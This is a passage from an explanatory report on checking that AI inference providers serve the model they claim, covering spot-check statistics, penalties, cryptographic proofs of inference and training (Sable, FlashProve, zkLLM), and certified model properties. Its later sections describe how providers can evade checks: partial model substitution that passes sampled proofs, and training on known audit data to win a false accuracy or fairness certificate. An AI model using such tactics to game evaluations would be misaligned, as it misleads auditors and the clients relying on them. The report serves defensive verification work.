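AFTUNE still relies on the TEE being secure, and Jin and colleagues describe no check on how the provider picks each token. The provider also has to agree to keep the records. Lu and colleagues rule out such methods for users of coding agents because those users can't count on the provider to cooperate.

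### How many answers to check

The calculation is the same as for a client's test requests. If a share *c* of the provider's answers is false and the checker examines *k* random answers without error, the chance of catching at least one false answer is

1 − (1 − c)ᵏ

If the provider substitutes another model for 2% of answers, ten checks have an 18% chance of catching it and 150 checks have a 95% chance. The total number of answers hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the number of checks. The same 150 checks cover 1.5% of 10,000 answers or 0.0015% of ten million, so sampling adds proportionally very little computation for large services. Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of catching a provider that falsifies one record in a thousand. For a large model, those checks might take about 30 server processors running all day, without GPUs.

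A less reliable check needs a larger sample. If 2% of answers come from a substitute model and each check has only a 50% chance of recognising one, then on average only 1% of checks will detect a substitute. The checker therefore needs about twice as many answers to have the same 95% chance of detecting at least one.

Sampling is unlikely to catch a provider that falsifies one important answer. If the provider gives 10,000 answers, checking a random 150 of them has a 1.5% chance of including the false one. A client who depends on a particular answer, such as a medical recommendation, should have that answer checked.

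### Penalties and false alarms

A provider deciding whether to cheat will weigh the gain against the chance of getting caught and the penalty. In the earlier example, substituting 2% of answers adds 10 cents of profit per million tokens, or $100 on a billion tokens. If the provider keeps this money either way, cheating stops paying once

chance of detection × penalty > gain

Any penalty above about $105 is enough with 150 checks, but with ten checks it has to exceed about $550. Losing the customer can serve as the penalty, since an honest provider would earn $4,000 on the next billion tokens. Jin and colleagues similarly argue that a single detection would permanently destroy a client's trust.

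This works less well against a provider that can reopen under another name, as many anonymous resellers could. A provider that substitutes every answer gains $5,000 on a billion tokens. One check would expose it, but if that check comes after the client has paid, the provider has made more than the $4,000 it stands to lose. Earlier checks would help, as would a deposit that the provider forfeits if it fails a check.

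Heavy penalties also make false alarms more serious. If each check has a 1% chance of wrongly failing an honest answer, 150 independent checks have a 78% chance of at least one false alarm. A contract that penalized every failed check would therefore penalize most honest providers. To avoid this, the checker can pool the evidence into a single test, as Token-DiFR does, or require an exact rerun before imposing a penalty.

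## Cryptographic proofs of inference and of certified properties

With a cryptographic proof, the client does not have to trust a chip maker or rely on a checker who holds the model's weights. Producing the proof takes the most computation, although the amount needed has fallen sharply since 2024.

### Why checking can cost less than computing

Most of a language model's computation is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose a provider multiplies the matrices A and B and reports the result C. The client could repeat the multiplication, but checking C with Freivalds' algorithm takes much less computation. The client picks a list of random numbers, r, and compares A(Br) with Cr. If C = AB, the two must be equal.

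Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the provider reports 51 instead of 50. The client picks r = (2, 3) and computes

Br = (28, 38)

A(Br) = (104, 236)

Cr = (104, 239)

The last two lines differ, so the client rejects the result.

The client would have missed the error if the second number in r had been zero. In general, if C is wrong, some row of C − AB contains a nonzero number. At most one value of the matching entry in r can hide that error, whatever the other entries are. If the client picks each entry at random from a billion possible values, a wrong result passes with probability at most one in a billion.

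Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices by the ordinary method takes about 69 billion multiplications (4,096³). The check takes about 50 million (3 × 4,096²), roughly 1,400 times fewer.

The client needs A to run this check, though, and in a language model A holds the weights. Modern proof systems also test a calculation at random points, but the client uses a commitment to the weights instead of the weights themselves.

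### Turning a model into a statement to prove

Two systems from November 2026 can do this for large language models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, and Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a system from the company MoonMath.ai. In outline, a provider that uses Sable goes through these steps:

1. It publishes a commitment to the weights.
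2. It runs the model and commits to a record of the numbers computed along the way.
3. It expresses each step of the model as equations that the recorded numbers must satisfy.
4. It combines the equations using random numbers and proves that the combination holds.
5. It reveals the committed data at a few random points, with evidence that the values match the commitments.

The provider has to commit to its record before it learns the random numbers, or it could adjust the record to fit them. It computes the numbers by hashing everything it has committed to so far, and it cannot predict or choose the result. Because no client has to send the numbers, anyone can check the finished proof later.

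For step 4, Sable relies on the "sumcheck", a way to prove the total of a very long sum. Suppose the provider claims that four committed numbers, 3, 5, 2 and 7, add up to 17. The formula

f(x, y) = 3 − x + 2y + 3xy

gives these four numbers when x and y are each 0 or 1. The provider adds the values for y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, 8 + x. The client confirms that this gives 8 and 9 for the two values of x, which add up to 17. It then picks a random x, say 4, for which the formula gives 12.

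Now the provider has to show that f(4, 0) and f(4, 1) add up to 12. It sends f(4, y) = −1 + 14y, and the client confirms that −1 and 13 add up to 12. The client picks a random y, say 2, which gives 27. Finally, the provider opens its commitment at the point (4, 2) to show that f(4, 2) = 27.

If the provider had claimed a total of 18, it would have had to send a false formula in the first round. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the false formula would almost certainly give the wrong value at a random x. The provider would then have to defend another false claim. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a million terms takes about 20 rounds.

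### Why proving is slow

Equations made of additions and multiplications describe matrix products well, but they do not fit other parts of a language model. The softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, uses exponentials, and the model also rounds numbers throughout. Sable handles such steps with a table that lists each allowed input and its output. The provider has to prove that every input-output pair in its record appears in the table.

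If the record contains the entries a₁, a₂ and so on, and m(v) is how often it uses the table entry v, the provider proves that

Σ 1/(Z − aᵢ) = Σ m(v)/(Z − v)

at a random value of Z. Suppose the table contains 2, 5 and 7, and the record uses 2 twice and 5 once. Both sides are then 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5). If the provider had used a 6, the left side would include 1/(Z − 6), which the right side could match only at a few unlucky values of Z.

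Proof systems also calculate with remainders after division by a prime number, so they can accept false equations. If the prime is 11, then 5 × 7 = 35 leaves a remainder of 2, and the system would accept "5 × 7 = 2" as true. Sable's prime is about 2.1 billion, and some sums in a language model come close to it. The provider therefore also has to prove that the numbers stay within limits, which requires more lookups.

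For a text of 16,384 tokens and the model Qwen2.5-32B, Solberg counts about 600 billion committed numbers and 700 billion lookups. These do not fit in a server's memory, so Sable processes the model one layer at a time and recomputes numbers it cannot store.

Proving attention, the part of a language model that compares each token with the earlier ones, takes especially heavy computation. Doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons, and each one goes through the softmax. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which describes a system for proving training, reports that the softmax took 56% to 64% of the proving time for models with one to two billion weights. *NanoZK* (2026) also identifies attention as the bottleneck. In its experiments, the general-purpose tool EZKL stopped at a small model width because it ran out of the machine's 64 gigabytes of memory.

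Quantisation reduces the compute needed to run a model, but has less effect on the compute needed for proving. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), lengthening the text from 4 to 32 tokens increased proving time by about 1.8 times, much more than changing the precision of the weights did.

### The model in the proof is an integer copy

A proof needs one exact result, but rounding prevents ordinary inference from reliably giving one. Sable and FlashProve therefore replace the model with a version that calculates only in whole numbers.

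The replacement does not behave exactly like the original. Solberg found that the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B had the same top-ranked next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions in a set of Wikipedia articles. For FlashProve, the top-ranked token differed at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. The effect on benchmark scores can be small. Sable's integer versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU and within 1.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

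A provider that uses Sable has to serve the integer version, and clients need separate accuracy figures for it, as they would for any other quantised copy. The integer version need not be slow. On one GPU with 32 simultaneous requests, Solberg's software generated 429 tokens per second, compared with 542 for a common 8-bit version and 270 for the 16-bit original, which left less memory for simultaneous requests.

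A provider might prefer to serve the ordinary model and prove the integer version afterwards. Song objects that the two will sometimes choose different tokens, and an honest provider then cannot produce a proof. These failures depend on hidden numbers inside the model, so repeated failures could leak information about those numbers.

### From the certificate to the answer

The same tools can prove that a model has a certified property. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, use the example of an insurance company whose model approves or denies claims. An auditor wants to know that the model is accurate, and the company wants to keep it secret. The process has five steps:

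1. The company gives the auditor a commitment to its model.
2. The company proves that the committed model reaches the required accuracy on the auditor's test data.
3. The auditor signs the commitment, which serves as the certificate.
4. A customer submits a claim, and the company returns a decision with a proof that the committed model produced it from that claim.
5. The customer checks the proof and confirms that it refers to the commitment in the certificate.

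For accuracy, the company proves that

wrong answers on the test data / number of test questions ≤ t

where t is the highest error rate the auditor accepts. For fairness, it can prove that the approval rates for two groups differ by less than a set amount. If it also commits to its training data, it can prove that running a stated training method on that data produces the committed model.

The company does not have to hand over its model or its data, which existing certification services have required for such claims. The hospital in the earlier example could prove its claim about its training data without showing anyone the records. As with attestation, it could not prove that the records are real.

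South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) built an early version of this process in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*. A developer publishes test results with proofs that contain a hash of the weights, and later proves individual answers against the same hash. They demonstrated it on small models, including image classifiers and a GPT-2-style language model. The proofs hide the weights but reveal the general type of model.

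A developer can publish its test results with a separate proof for each test question or with a single proof of the overall score. Separate proofs let outsiders calculate other measures from the results, such as whether a face-recognition model does worse on some groups of people, but a competitor could use the same results to train a copycat model. A single proof avoids this risk, but it requires extra computation and hides any differences between groups.

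The provider can answer immediately, before producing the proof. South and colleagues suggest sending the proof seconds or minutes later, or keeping the data needed for it and producing it only if the client challenges the answer.

Such proofs would protect clients who buy through a reseller. Anthropic mentions the threats of a routing service that secretly substitutes a model to save money and an attacker who tampers with the text on its way to the user. Neither could produce a valid proof for the substituted or altered answer. The intruder at Prime Intellect could not have done so either, because the altered weights would not have matched a commitment to the originals. However, the client has to get the commitment from the developer or the auditor, since a dishonest reseller could supply a commitment to its own cheap model.

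### What proofs have cost

In 2022, Kang and colleagues produced the first cryptographic proof of inference for a network that classifies full-size photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures. Training was harder to prove. *Laminator* (Duddu et al., 2024) cites a proving time of 72 seconds per epoch, or pass through the training data, for logistic regression, a far simpler model than a neural network.

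Proofs for language models with billions of weights arrived in 2024 with the zkLLM system. According to Karvonen and colleagues, it needed 986 seconds to commit to LLaMA-2-13B and 803 seconds to prove one run of the model. They repeat an estimate that a 2,000-token answer would therefore take 18 days to prove, plus 23 days for the commitments. This estimate looks far too high because it assumes a new proof and a new commitment for each token. A provider can reuse a commitment to the weights, and one proof can cover a whole answer, as Sable's proofs do.

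In 2025, Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, presented a faster method for small models. The newest systems handle much larger ones:

| Year | System | Model | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | zkLLM | LLaMA-2-13B | 803 s for one run |
| 2025 | zkGPT | GPT-2 | About 22 s on an ordinary processor |
| 2026 | Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens on one GPU |
| 2026 | Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 398 s for 16,384 tokens on one GPU |
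| 2026 | FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | About 9 s per 1,024 tokens on one GPU, in batches of 24 |

FlashProve can be fast on a model as large as Llama 4 Maverick because the model uses only about 16 billion of its weights for each token. Solberg calculates that Sable takes 40 to 64 times less time per weight and token than zkLLM did.

Proving still takes much longer than running the model. Solberg reports that it takes 41 to 50 times as long with Sable. For FlashProve, Song reports 71 to 93 times as long, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports 70 to 95 times.

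These ratios overstate how long proving takes relative to generating a long answer. Song's figure compares proving with "prefill", in which a model processes a finished text all at once. Solberg's ratio implies that the model processes 4,096 tokens in about two seconds, also far faster than it can generate them. At 429 tokens per second, generating 4,096 tokens takes about 10 seconds of GPU time, so the proof takes roughly ten times as long as generation.

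Solberg estimates that proving a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents at public GPU prices, or about $15.60 per million tokens. The provider in the earlier example charges $10 per million tokens, so it could not afford to prove every answer. Proving one answer in a hundred would cost it about 16 cents per million tokens served.

The client also has to download and check the proof. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is about 141 megabytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core. FlashProve's proofs are smaller, at about 19 megabytes per request. In tests reported in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM's proof for Llama-2-7B was only 183 kilobytes and took 2.36 seconds to check, but it took 388 seconds to produce.

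### What a proof covers and what it reveals

A Sable proof covers every token of an answer, including the random choices and where the answer stops. The random choices depend on a number from the client, so the provider can't keep trying until it gets an answer it likes.

By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the token the model considers most likely after a given text. It does not show that the same model wrote that text, so a cheap model could have written it, much as under TOPLOC. FlashProve has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored answer, but by a looser standard, and it does not check random sampling. It also accepts an answer that the provider has cut short. This comparison comes from Solberg, whose system competes with FlashProve.

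FlashProve's proofs hide the weights, which is a major advantage for closed models. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the model's calculations, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would be enough to reconstruct the weights. A developer with secret weights could not use Sable as it stands. It is meant for open-weight models and for auditors who can handle large proofs.

Clients could download an open-weight model, but might not have room to store it. *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) describes a method that lets a client run Llama 2-70B on somebody else's computer with 179 megabytes of local storage instead of 140 gigabytes.

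Both the mathematics and the software have to be right. FlashProve's developers proved its protocol secure in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, but only tested the programs that implement it. A bug in the client's checking program could still make the client accept a false proof.

### Proving only part of the work

Random sampling can reduce the computation that proofs require, as it does for recomputation. Song proposes FlashProve-Next, which is independent of Anthropic. The provider serves the ordinary model, commits to a record of each answer, and proves only randomly chosen pieces of the calculation. Each piece must be correct within a small margin for rounding, so the provider doesn't need an integer copy of the model.

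The saving comes with a weaker guarantee. At the default settings, a provider could have a cheaper model write just under half the tokens of every answer and still pass. Song concedes that the guarantee does not cover this. The provider would have to keep both models running but could save up to about half of its computing costs. Song chose the default settings to catch cruder cheating, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model, which makes nearly all of the work count as wrong. A client can demand a limit of 10% instead, but the provider then has to prove 2,073 pieces instead of 315, which is about 6.6 times as much work. The prototype is also still slow, taking 450 seconds to produce one proof for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. Song has not finished proving that this version hides the weights.

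*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a much faster method, which checks one path through the network. The provider needs 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the calculation, and the client needs about 12 milliseconds to check the proof. But the proof includes the weights along the path, so the method is poorly suited to a developer who wants to keep all the weights secret.

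### Proofs of training

A developer might want to prove how it trained a model, for example to show that it used only certain data. Training takes far more computation than producing a single answer, so a complete proof of training is infeasible for large models.

In *zkLLMPoT* (October 2026), the developer answers challenges that each cover 512 tokens. A challenge takes 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million weights and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. The developer must also commit to the weights, which takes about half an hour for the larger model.

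If the larger model had trained on a trillion tokens, covering them all would take about two billion challenges, or some 8,000 years at this speed. A verifier could instead choose 150 challenges at random, which would take about five and a half hours. As with spot checks of answers, this would have a 95% chance of catching a developer that falsified 2% of the training, if each challenge reliably exposes a false step.

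Secure hardware is much cheaper for this purpose, since attestation added almost nothing to the time for fine-tuning in Chantasantitam and colleagues' experiments.

### A valid certificate for a bad model

Luck and colleagues found a serious weakness in the certification process. They produced a model that an auditor would certify as more than 99% accurate but that answered fewer than 30% of new questions correctly, even though those questions came from the same distribution as the auditor's.

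The cryptography worked as intended. The provider committed to one model, trained it by the stated method, proved its accuracy on the audit data and could then have served that same model. A client who checked the proof supplied with an answer would have learned correctly that the certified model produced it, but the certified accuracy would not have applied to the client's questions.

The provider succeeded because it knew the audit data before it committed to a model and could choose its training data accordingly. The certificate proved that the model did well on the audit data, but the client needs to know that it would probably do well on new data.

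An insurance company could exploit this gap by passing an audit that requires 95% accuracy and then wrongly denying most of its customers' claims. Luck and colleagues showed that a provider can deceive fairness audits in the same way, and that knowing a small part of the audit data can be enough. Statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data do not reliably reveal the deception.

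Researchers examined nine published certification schemes and judged six to be at least partly vulnerable. Two schemes that certify fairness and one that certifies differential privacy were clearly vulnerable. The privacy scheme uses no audit data, but a provider could still obtain a certificate that promised much more privacy than the model gave. The other three of the six certify accuracy. Their descriptions omit some details of the audit but suggest using public datasets, which a provider could study in advance.

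The remedy is to test the model on data independent of both the model and its training data. To achieve this, the provider can commit to the model before the auditor draws the test questions. A model that is right 30% of the time then has about a six in a million chance of answering ten questions in a row correctly (0.3¹⁰). Luck and colleagues prove that a model that passes such an audit will also have the certified property on new data from the same distribution, up to a small error. They add that this approach can repair some of the nine schemes.

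The auditor cannot safely reuse questions that a provider has seen. Each new model needs a fresh set, which may be expensive if doctors or other experts have to supply the correct answers. Public benchmarks are unsuitable because providers can see those questions too. A cryptographic proof of a high score on one, such as South and colleagues' system produces, is therefore weak evidence of how the model will do elsewhere.

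Even a properly run audit covers only the kind of data the auditor collected. If a hospital's patients differ from those in the audit, the certified accuracy may not hold for them, so the hospital would still have to test the model on its own cases.
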